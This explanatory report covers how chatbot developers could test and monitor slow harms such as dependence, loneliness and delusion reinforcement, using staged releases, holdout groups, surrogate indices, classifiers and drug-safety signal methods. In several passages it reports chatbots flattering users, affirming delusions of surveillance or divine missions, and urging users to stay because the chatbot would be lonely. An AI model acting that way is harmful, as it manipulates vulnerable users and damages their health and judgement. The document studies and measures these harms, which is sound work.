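- **Memory.** A chatbot that remembers last month's conversations can pick up a delusion or an intimate relationship where it left off. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so their results can't show what happens in an account with months of history.
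- **Personality.** In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model. Making a cold model slightly warmer could therefore increase attachment, while the same change to a very warm model could reduce it.
- **Voice.** The trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between voice and text, but its participants used ChatGPT only lightly. It can't justify adding a more humanlike voice to a companion app that people use for hours.

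A new system prompt may also change the model's personality, even without retraining. Evidence from an earlier model is more likely to apply to a faster one that writes the same kind of replies, though people might use the new model more because of its speed.

### Four weeks with paid volunteers

The most direct substitute for public use is a private trial. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to either the unreleased model or the current one and follow them for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar trial with versions of an open model.

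A trial before launch would need about 1,500 people per group to detect an increase in dependency like the one Kirk and colleagues found with warm models. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI, paying 3,000 volunteers for four weeks would cost $480,000, plus staff and computing. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks probably cost more, since its 700,000 hours of GPU time would have cost $700,000 even at a dollar an hour.

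A four-week delay is a much bigger drawback. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical commentary, criticizes Anthropic for now releasing models only a month or two apart, and a trial could take up most of that interval. A developer could start the trial on a nearly finished version while other tests continue, but if the final version has a different personality, the developer would again have to apply evidence from one version to another. Still, developers have some choice in how long to wait, depending on which risks they think justify a delay. Anthropic, for example, postponed a model by six weeks for security.

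Secrecy is a more serious objection for the most capable models. OpenAI encrypted GPT-6 Astra and at first restricted even its own staff's access because of the model's hacking abilities. Giving 3,000 strangers access to it for a month would be hard to defend, but the volunteers would need only a chat window with the usual safeguards and no tools. Some would still leak what the model could do, but that is mainly a commercial problem.

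Problems with the volunteers are harder to fix. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who agree to such studies may not be typical, and may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them. Someone hiding a delusion from their family may not want to share it with a company. A developer could reduce these problems by recruiting people who already use chatbots heavily, but deliberately enrolling people in the middle of a psychotic episode would be unethical. Even if none of the 1,500 people using the new model developed a delusion, the true risk could be as high as 2 in 1,000.

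### Harms that stay out of reach

A developer can test a great deal before launch by combining these methods. What remains depends on the harm.

| Harm | What a developer can find before launch | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | How often the model flatters, and its immediate effects on judgement | Effects on relationships after several months |
| Delusion reinforcement | Whether the model feeds a delusion or recovers from a bad reply | How often it makes someone seriously ill |
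| Emotional dependence | Early attachment, and common effects within four weeks | Rare, severe dependence, and whether attachment lasts |
| Loneliness | A small average increase, with a large enough trial | Friendships that fade over a year |
| Loss of skill | Whether people hand over work they used to do themselves | Decline that takes months without practice |
| Convergence of views | Whether the model nudges different people the same way | The result when millions of people use it |

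Before launch, it is easier to test whether a model encourages delusions than to measure how many users would be harmed by them. A tester can find in an afternoon that a model tells people they have been chosen to save Europe, and that should be enough to stop a launch. But if 1 in 10,000 users would need hospital treatment, a private trial is unlikely to include the 30,000 or so people needed to be reasonably sure of seeing even one case.

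The slowest harms are hard to test for before launch because a trial would take months, however much a developer spent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. A six-month trial of Opus 4.5 starting on its release date would have ended after both successors were out, and holding a model back for that long would mean launching one that was already out of date. Developers will have to learn from public use how six months with a chatbot affects people, so it is important to release the model in a way that leaves a comparison group.

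## Designing a staged release that yields evidence

Releasing a model to 1% of users, then to 10% and then to everyone limits the damage if something goes badly wrong. To find out whether the model makes people lonelier or more dependent, a developer also needs a comparison group, an outcome chosen in advance and enough time at each step. Without these, the rollout will reveal little beyond crashes and complaints.

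A staged release can include a comparison group and still miss harms that develop slowly. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber releases changes to its app. In the paper's example, the share of users with a new feature rises over five days from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%. For the first four days, an equal share of users without the feature serves as the comparison group. The software is designed to catch faults, so it compares the two groups' logins, orders and crashes. This process would not detect that a chatbot was slowly isolating its users.

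Several short steps also can't substitute for one long step. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that experiments at LinkedIn took an average of four steps to reach everyone, at about six days a step. The process lasted almost a month, but people who joined at the last step had used the feature for less than a week when it ended. Experimenters could measure effects in week four only in the first group, and only if they were still comparing it with people who didn't have the feature.

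### Choosing the outcome and the people

The developer should start by naming a harm and the measurement that would reveal it. "Emotional dependence" is too vague to test by itself, but the developer could measure the difference in average reliance scores between users of the new and old models 12 weeks after first use. The developer should also decide the smallest difference that would matter, because that determines how many people the release needs to include.

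The developer must next choose who takes part. A random sample of existing users represents the public best. Volunteers who ask for early access are easier to recruit and more willing to answer questions, and the developer can still make the comparison fair by randomly assigning them to the two models. But the results then apply to people who like trying new models. Limiting the first stage to adults is sensible, though it leaves the effects on children unknown. Of the 185 reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 13 concerned people under 18.

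A random sample may also contain too few of the people most at risk. Among the British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. A random sample of 4,000 would include about 160 daily users, or 80 in each group, which is too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.44 standard deviations. Reserving half the places for daily users would lower that threshold to about 0.13. The developer must then give them less weight when estimating the average effect on everyone.

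Developers can also over-sample heavy users without meaning to. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn that short experiments include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't log in during the test. Their paper reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared their experience of predicting long-term effects.

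### Assigning access and timing each stage

The developer should choose at random which users get the new model. If the keenest users get it first, any later difference between them and other users may come from their keenness rather than from the model. Those who stay on the old model form the holdout group. The comparison is most precise when the two groups are the same size. By the formula Xu and colleagues use, an experiment that holds back only 5% of its users needs about five times as many people in total to match the precision of an equal split. The developer should also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who soon stop using the new model, since they may have stopped because it upset them.

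A holdout group on the old model can only show how the two models' effects differ. To measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, some people must go without one.

A stage should last longer than the expected latency of the harm it is meant to detect. Munkholm and Østergaard described a student who developed mania over eight weeks of intense use. For a harm with that latency, an eight-week stage would end just as the first cases were due. A twelve-week stage would leave four weeks to find them. The developer should count each person's weeks from their first use, since someone who joins in the third week of a four-week stage has at most two weeks of exposure when it ends.

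A short stage can miss most of a harm that grows gradually. According to Sigerson and colleagues, changes to what a social media site shows can take about a month to reach half of their eventual effect on daily visits. If a chatbot's effect on loneliness grew at the same rate, with the remaining gap halving every month, a one-week stage would show 15% of the eventual effect, a four-week stage 48% and a twelve-week stage 86%. Nobody knows whether loneliness follows this curve, so it would be wise to survey people several times to see whether the effect is still growing when the stage ends.

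### Surveys, stopping rules and a public plan

Usage logs record what the model wrote and when people used it, but they can't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends, and they end when a person stops using the chatbot. Surveys can cover both gaps, but people may not remember how often they used the chatbot or notice that it flattered them, so a developer needs both kinds of data and should keep surveying people who leave. When Zhang and colleagues reached 439 Character.AI users again after about a year, 108 of them no longer used chatbots, so a study based only on logs would have lost about a quarter of the group.

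Before the stage starts, the developer should write down what would make it stop early. The developer can't run an ordinary test every week and stop at the first significant result, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing ten times at the usual 5% level gives a false-alarm rate of about 19%. A sequential test avoids this by requiring stronger evidence each time than an ordinary test does. Zhao, Liu and Deb ran Uber's sequential test hourly for a week, or 168 times, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% once they had allowed for repeated visits by the same user.

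The thresholds for widening or pausing a release matter as much as the statistical test. LinkedIn's software allows up to a 20% chance of widening a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking one that is acceptable. If the result is still unclear after seven days, it recommends going ahead. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. A developer can't identify slow harms quickly, so it should accept a higher risk of false alarms and not treat an unclear result as a pass. Some stopping rules need no statistics. For example, the developer could pause the stage if reviewers find that the model encouraged even one participant to attempt suicide.

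Publishing the plan beforehand makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the data. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they say so. Zhao and colleagues, who paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, switched to a different statistical model after registering their plan, but they disclosed the switch and reported that the planned kind of analysis gave similar results. Li and colleagues want companies to state which people, product settings and follow-up periods their safety evidence covers. A published plan would commit a company to those details before it knew whether the results were unfavorable.

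### What online experiments can contribute

Internet companies have run long experiments for years, mostly to protect revenue. Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that the company keeps a holdout group away from all the changes to measure their combined effect over time. One such group, 0.5% of its users, has seen no ads since 2013.

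A long holdout is most useful when a change's short-term effect is the opposite of its long-term effect. Facebook once removed several quality controls, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues say that such reversals are rare, citing a review of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They add, however, that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Making an AI more flattering is arguably such a change, since flattery may please people at first and serve them badly later. The Netflix tests measured business outcomes, so they are weak evidence that short tests would catch harm to users.

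Withholding a release from some users is useful only if someone has decided what to learn from it. Xu and colleagues found that most of LinkedIn's long-term holdouts ended "without any learning". They recommend a holdout only when there is good reason to expect people's responses to change over time, which is the concern with chatbots.

#### Google's method for measuring changes in users

Google wanted to know whether people who saw many poor ads gradually learned to ignore ads. Comparing clicks during a long A/B test couldn't show this by itself, because the two groups were seeing different ads. The difference in clicks combined the immediate effect of the ads with any change in the people. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the two effects.

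In the first, Google showed the groups different ads for about three months and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference that remained had to come from the earlier ads' effect on users. Google also compared the groups before the test to check that they started out alike.

This design produces no result until the treatment ends. For the second design, Google kept one group on the new ads throughout and showed them daily to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old ones. Each day, both groups saw the same ads, but one had seen them for weeks and the other for a day. By comparing the groups, Google could measure changes in users' habits as they happened. In the ten cases that Hohnhold and colleagues plotted, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Partly because of these findings, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search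 pages over two years.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) says that the method could work outside advertising. For chatbots, a developer could compare people who have used a warm model for eight weeks with people who start using it today. If the first group brings it more personal problems, the eight weeks must have changed the users, because both groups now have the same model.

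The version that ends by giving everyone the same treatment is riskier to copy. People rarely miss an ad, but someone attached to a chatbot may be upset when its personality changes. Their survey answers the following week would reflect the loss of the old personality as well as its earlier effects on them. A developer could reduce this problem by surveying them again a month later.

#### Predicting late outcomes from early signals

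The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a way to shorten the wait for long-term outcomes by combining several early signals into one prediction, called a surrogate index. A developer would use older data on people's early signals and later outcomes to work out a formula that predicts the outcomes from the signals. It would then apply the formula to the two groups in a new experiment and compare the predictions.

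Suppose that among past users, each extra point of reliance in week four was associated with 0.01 standard deviations more loneliness a year later, and each extra evening a week with friends was associated with 0.10 less. If a new model raises reliance by 3 points and reduces time with friends by a fifth of an evening a week, the developer can use the index after four weeks to predict that loneliness will be 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 standard deviations higher a year later.

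*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method:

1. The new experiment assigns people fairly, as random assignment does.
2. The early signals capture the whole effect of the new model on the later outcome.
3. The signals predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the older data.

The second assumption fails if the new model also keeps people up at night and none of the signals measures sleep. Hidden differences between people, such as how lonely they already were, can distort the prediction too. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such an index can get the direction of an effect wrong.

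The method has worked well for revenue. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on more than the first month of data were indistinguishable from the actual effect on revenue over 18 months. It may work less well for predicting loneliness from early reliance on a chatbot, because early revenue is part of the 18-month total, while reliance and loneliness are different outcomes.

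Learning the formula from past experiments is safer than learning it from ordinary records, but it requires at least as many long experiments as there are signals in the index, and chatbot researchers don't have them yet. According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so long experiments provide little evidence about really dangerous changes. Chance can also create a false link between early signals and later outcomes, because a group that happens to contain more lonely people will look bad on both. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each experiment at random, then taking the early signals from one half and the later outcomes from the other.

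#### Delayed access and temporary withdrawal

Some people will object to being held back indefinitely. With delayed access, everyone who signs up gets the new model, but the developer randomly assigns them to get it now or in 12 weeks. It then compares the groups just before the second one gets access. It can also compare them 12 weeks later, when one group has had 24 weeks with the model and the other 12, to see whether the extra time made a difference. But nobody is left without the new model after week 12, so a harm that both groups develop equally would not show up in the later comparison.

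Near the end of a stage, the developer could also test for dependence by paying a random selection of people from each group to give up chatbots for two weeks. If people who had the new model find this harder than people who had the old one, that is better evidence of dependence than their answers while they still have access. Zhao and colleagues asked even their control group to abstain for a day, partly so that the two groups' expectations would differ less. A ban is hard to enforce, and only 81% of the people who finished the study's two-week ban fully kept to it.

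### A worked timetable

Suppose a developer has a chatbot with 500 million users and a new model that may be more addictive than the old one. It plans to release the new model in three stages lasting four, 12 and 24 weeks. It measures loneliness, hospital admissions with delusions, and the dependency profile that Kirk and colleagues used, in which people want the AI more while liking it less.

The numbers below are based on two illustrative rates: 21% of people on the old model show the dependency profile, and 1 in 10,000 users of either model has such an admission every 12 weeks. They also rest on the assumption that the developer learns of every admission in the second and third stages. A "clean" result means that the two groups turn out the same, and the limits come from 95% confidence intervals.

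| Stage | People on each model | Final surveys | Average rise in loneliness ruled out | Extra dependency ruled out | Extra admissions ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 2,000 on each | 1,600 in each group | Above 0.07 standard deviations | More than 28 per 1,000 | More than about 2 per 1,000, if there are none |
| Twelve weeks | 100,000 on each | 6,000 in each group | Above 0.04 | More than 15 per 1,000 | More than 9 per 100,000 |
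| 24 weeks at full scale | 500,000 on the old model, everyone else on the new one | 25,000 in each group | Above 0.02 | More than 7 per 1,000 | More than 4 per 100,000 |

If the first stage finds no harm, the new model probably doesn't cause widespread dependence or a clear rise in loneliness within a month. Harms that start later would remain possible. The result would also give very little reassurance about delusions, since the stage could miss a risk of just under 2 per 1,000, which would mean almost a million people if everyone had the model.

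Results are rarely clear-cut. If measured loneliness rose by 0.05 standard deviations in the first stage, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the true rise could be as large as 0.12. A developer that reported only "no significant difference" would hide that possibility.

The second stage covers harms that take two months to appear, such as mania like the student's. The developer should expect about ten admissions in each group if the models are equally safe. If the new model doubled the risk, this stage would have only a 45% chance of detecting it. A clean result would still be consistent with eight extra admissions per 100,000 people, or 40,000 across all users. If the developer learned of only half the admissions, the limit would rise from 9 to about 12 per 100,000.

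At full scale, the holdout group is 0.1% of users, or 500,000 people. It should have about 100 admissions over 24 weeks, enough to detect an increase much smaller than a doubling. Finding no increase would rule out a rise of more than about 20% in admissions. A smaller rise could still go undetected and mean nearly 20,000 extra admissions across the whole user base, and the stage would miss any harm that takes a year to appear.

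The people from the first two stages should stay in their original groups throughout. By the end, the first 2,000 people on the new model will have used it for 40 weeks and the next 100,000 for 36, and the matching holdout groups will never have had it. If the developer moved the holdout users to the new model after each stage, it would lose its longest comparisons.

This plan delays the full launch by 16 weeks, which is longer than the gap between the releases of some recent models. A developer that refused to wait could launch after the first stage and keep following the first group, who would be four weeks ahead of the public. If that group began to show a harm in week 12, most other users would be in week eight, and the developer would have some time to act. But hundreds of millions of people would already be using the model.

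### How such a study can go wrong

Developers often update a model before a stage ends, and Sigerson and colleagues list constantly changing products among the unsolved problems of long experiments. If developers change the model's personality in week six, the twelve-week result covers six weeks of one model followed by six of another. Recording the exact version used in each conversation, or sending the model the same set of test prompts every week, would show when the change happened. The best protection is to freeze the model for people in the study. When an urgent safety fix can't wait, both groups should get it, and the developer should report results from before and after the change.

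Holdout users may also turn to rival products. If 30% of them start using a competitor's chatbot that is just as harmful as the new model, the measured harm will shrink by 30%, and the study will need about twice as many people to detect it. A sudden fall in use among the holdout group is a warning sign, but the developer can't see what people do elsewhere and has to ask them. The browser extension Zhao and colleagues used read the account's history, so it could detect messages sent to ChatGPT from any device, but not the use of a different chatbot on a phone.

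The people who suffer most may leave, so the developer should compare how many people leave each group and what their last answers were. It can then test how much the missing people might change the result. Suppose that, in the first stage, 21% of those who answer in each group show the dependency profile, so the groups appear not to differ. If the true figure is 30% among the 400 missing users of the new model, the total for that group is 22.8%, and the study has missed 18 extra cases per 1,000 people. A statistical correction like the one Zhang and colleagues used can help, but it relies on assumptions about the people who are missing. It would be better to choose a small random sample of them and make a real effort to reach them, by phone if necessary.

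A stage that is too small to detect a rare harm produces the same result as a stage in which no harm occurred. The only defence is to calculate beforehand how large a risk the stage could miss, and to publish that figure with the result. The same applies to harms that appear too slowly for the stage to detect. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, about three quarters of the people whose length of use was known had used a chatbot for at least five months. That is how long they had used it, not how long the harm took to appear, but it is a reason not to treat 12 weeks without observed harm as conclusive.

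### Consent, and the objection that users become test subjects

Many people dislike the idea of a company experimenting on its customers, and they may feel that a developer has no right to decide by chance who gets a model that could make them dependent. The usual reply is that releasing the model to everyone is also an experiment, with far more subjects and no comparison group. If a new model caused one extra psychiatric emergency per 10,000 people in its first month, a first stage of 2,000 people would probably cause none, while an immediate launch to 500 million would cause 50,000, and the company might never learn that its model was responsible.

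Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, calls this double standard the "A/B illusion". In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) uses the term to mean the tendency to condemn a random comparison of two practices while accepting that someone may impose either one, untested, on everybody. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer argues that without experiments, decisions rest on "the intuitions of people who happen to become CEO of a company".

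Researchers disagree about how common the illusion is. Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Is randomization repugnant?* that people can object to an experiment even when they would approve of giving either option to everyone. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) found in *Experimentation Aversion* that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worse of its two options. When they corrected what they considered a statistical error in earlier work on Meyer's side of the debate, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested. If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people who object to a staged release mostly object to the new model, and they should object at least as much to a full launch.

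The reply is convincing when the company would launch the model anyway. It doesn't justify giving anyone a version the company already has good reason to think is harmful, because the company could choose not to release it. OpenAI could not have defended a twelve-week trial of its flattering April update by pointing out that a full launch would be worse. The reply also doesn't justify running the study and keeping the results secret, since the users then bear the risk and the public learns nothing.

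How much consent to seek depends on what the study involves. For random assignment, a clear notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough if the company would be willing to give either model to everyone. Asking about loneliness or suicidal thoughts requires explicit consent, as does reading someone's conversations to look for signs of illness. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and informed consent, and monitored participants' welfare throughout. A company could do the same for the few thousand people it surveys, even if it can't for everyone in the later stages.

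Asking for consent makes the evidence somewhat worse, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse. The developer should ask before assigning anyone to a model. If it asks afterwards, people who already dislike the new model may refuse more often, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

Asking for consent only at the start may not be enough for a 40-week study, because someone who signs up to try a writing assistant may be confiding in it about a divorce months later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which means going back to participants during the study so they can change what they agreed to. The developer should also offer help to a participant in crisis, even if the help makes that participant fare better than ordinary users would and the study therefore underestimates the harm.

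## Watching all users after release and tracing causes

After a full launch, a developer can look for harms that were too rare or too slow to show up in any trial. It has hundreds of millions of users to watch, but unless it kept a holdout group, it no longer has anyone to compare them with. The evidence comes from several sources, and each misses different people.

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
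|---|---|---|
| Classifiers run over conversations | How often certain statements and replies appear, and whether that changes | Whatever happens away from the chatbot |
| User surveys | Loneliness, sleep, friendships and how people see their own use | People who don't answer, and changes people don't notice |
| Complaints and incident databases | That a kind of harm may exist, often early | Users who are content with a chatbot that is harming them |
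| Doctors' reports | A diagnosis, a medical history and other possible causes | People who never seek help or never mention the chatbot |
| Court filings | Detailed logs and internal documents on single cases | Everyone who doesn't sue |

### Estimating a weekly rate

To estimate how many users show signs of psychosis in a week, a developer first defines what counts as a sign, ideally with clinicians. A classifier then labels a sample of the week's conversations. People read some of these conversations to measure how often the classifier is wrong, and the developer adjusts the count. Finally, the developer divides the number of users with at least one conversation that shows signs by the number of active users in the sample.

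The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column is based on 800 million weekly users, a number OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
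| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The suicide figure for messages covers a wider range of signs than the one for users, including implicit signs.

None of these figures measures harm caused by ChatGPT. The first row may include someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years, and the second may include someone who turned to ChatGPT because they were already suicidal. A weekly rate also can't show how many people are affected in a year. The annual total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people appear every week, to 29 million, if they are different people each week.

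OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rates. OpenAI had warned that later figures might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would change. A developer can keep figures comparable by running the same classifier on old and new conversations, if it has kept a sample of the old ones.

### Classifier errors when the condition is rare

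A classifier's precision is the share of flagged users who show the signs. Its recall is the share of users with the signs whom it flags. In its post, OpenAI gives neither figure for its weekly estimates, though it says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall.

Suppose that 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis. A classifier that flags 80% of them, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users, will flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Counting every flag as a case would give a rate of 0.14%, almost three times the true rate of 0.05%. The same classifier's flags would be much more reliable if the condition were common.

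| Users with real signs, per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |

A developer that knows the error rates can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.14% − 0.10%) / (80% − 0.10%), or about 0.05%. But small errors can change the result a lot. If the false-positive rate were 0.12%, the same flagged rate would imply a true rate of only 0.025%.

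Having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations is safer. By checking 500 flagged users, they could measure the precision of 29% to within about four percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure because the 100 people the classifier missed are among almost a million unflagged users. Clinicians would have to check about 10,000 unflagged users to find one of those people.

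Counting users instead of messages creates another problem, because each message is another chance to flag a user by mistake. Each week, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000 will flag about 0.05% of healthy users who send 50 messages and 0.5% of those who send 500. Heavy use would then appear to be linked to psychosis even if the two were unrelated.

Errors can also hide a real change. If the number of users with signs doubled from 500 to 1,000 per million, the flagged rate in the example would rise from 0.14% to 0.18%, an increase of only 29%.

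### Anthropic's study of users' judgement and agency

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

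Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Because about 40% of all conversations concerned software, the overall average greatly understates the rate in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

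The researchers also looked for signs that potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had typically regretted sending a message that Claude wrote for them. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But false positives could also make the figures too high.

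The check on the ratings was fairly loose. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier could rate every moderate conversation as severe and still pass. Such errors would greatly distort a count of rare severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 to look for a trend. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They do not attribute the rise to those models. The people who gave ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

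They also note that the rise took months, whereas a new model alone should cause a sudden jump. That argument is weaker for harms that develop over time, because if users gradually learn to defer to a new model, the effect should also take months to appear.

### Risky replies and harmed people

A developer can see what its chatbot wrote, but usually not what happened to the user. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose measuring only the chatbot's behaviour, without making claims about harm, because the same affectionate reply may be harmless to one person and damaging to another.

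The Microsoft team built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours, including claiming to be conscious, asking a user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely, presenting itself as better than human company, and promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. In the best system, a lightweight classifier picks out suspicious replies and a language model checks them. On test replies that a person had labelled, the system's precision averaged 86% and its recall 76%.

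Those error rates don't hold for other kinds of conversation. Precision was about 97% on a small set of replies from chats with delusional users, but about 76% on chats with Replika, the companion app. Role-play may partly explain the lower precision on Replika. The language model on its own flagged 27% of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body, and many of these contained stage directions, such as a hug written between asterisks.

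The paper's estimates of how common these behaviours are in ordinary conversations are also doubtful. Akpinar and colleagues report that the combined system flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged only 0.4%. But the combined system flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, so it should not flag more replies than the language model alone.

In long conversations with delusional users, the AI was about seven times as likely to encourage attachment after a reply that had already done so as after an average reply. Repeated flags therefore give a developer a better reason to investigate than a single flag. They still aren't evidence of harm, because all the conversations came from people who had already reported harm, and nobody had compared them with unharmed users.

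To close this gap, a developer would have to count the risky replies each user received over several weeks and then find out how that user was doing. If people who received 20 such replies lost no more friends than similar people who received none, the count would be a poor measure of social harm, even if the detector were accurate.

OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT had cut unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. These figures suggest that ChatGPT's replies improved, but they don't show that fewer users became ill or dependent.

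### Reports from users, doctors and courts

Complaints can alert a developer to a harm that nobody thought to measure. But people rarely complain about a chatbot they believe is helping them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users had adopted a false belief received more thumbs-up ratings than average, while conversations in which users regretted an action received fewer. Complaints would therefore alert a developer to regretted actions, such as sending an embarrassing text message, sooner than to delusions.

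Interviews and diaries can pick up changes that people don't see as problems. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Most had begun with tasks such as schoolwork and drifted into personal matters. One recalled, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the accounts could suggest questions for a larger survey.

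Doctors can diagnose an illness and look for other causes, such as drug use in the patient Shah and Morrin described, but they depend on what patients tell them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her medical records alone would not have connected her death with a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* reports that some patients mention using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it.

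Public incident databases rely heavily on news reports, so their counts rise and fall with press interest. Counts of lawsuits have a similar weakness, since a rise may reflect either more harm or more families finding lawyers. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more. New suits continued to appear, including one over the suicide of a young mother, reported in July in *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"* (Landymore, 2026).

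A complaint filed in court contains one side's allegations. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, it has an interest in saying so, but the advice is sound. Later stages can produce much better evidence, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which may reveal complete chat logs and what the company knew at the time. Even so, a verdict would settle responsibility for one person's harm without showing how many users the product harms.

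### Coincidence among a billion users

Some people will become psychotic while using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year. A billion users with that risk would have 266,000 first episodes a year, or about 5,100 a week.

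The statistical margin of error runs from 220,000 to 317,000, but the real uncertainty is wider because rates vary greatly between places and 79% of the studies in the review took place in Europe. Men had a higher risk than women, so the estimate also depends on who uses the product.

If 1% of the billion users are heavy users, 2,660 of them would have a first episode of psychosis each year by chance alone. Journalists and support groups have collected only a few hundred cases of chatbot-related delusions, so the number of cases can't prove that chatbots cause psychosis.

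It can't prove that they are safe either. If heavy use doubled the risk, it would cause another 2,660 cases a year but raise the total for all users by only 1%. National statistics would probably not reveal such a small increase.

At the base rate, only about 4,100 of 800 million users would have a first episode in a given week, whereas OpenAI estimated that 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of those 560,000 must be people with existing illnesses, people with milder or different symptoms, or false positives.

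The figure of 0.013% from Bergson and colleagues' hospital is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of users and messages in ordinary use. The similarity between them therefore means little, though Bergson and colleagues write that the figures converge.

Careless wording can make an association sound like a cause. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says in its headline that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, but its text says only that research has linked heavy use to such harm.

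### How drug regulators raise and confirm a signal

Drug regulators also receive many reports of events that may be coincidences. Doctors, patients and companies can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Analysts then look for a signal, a possible link that deserves investigation.

One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a chatbot regulator had 2,000 reports about one product, of which 100 mentioned delusions, and 10,000 reports about all other products, of which 200 mentioned delusions. The shares are 5% and 2%, so the ratio is 2.5. Drug analysts often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

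This method needs no count of users, which is useful when companies keep that number secret. But it can't measure risk. A newspaper story linking one chatbot to delusions could prompt many reports and raise the ratio without any change in the product.

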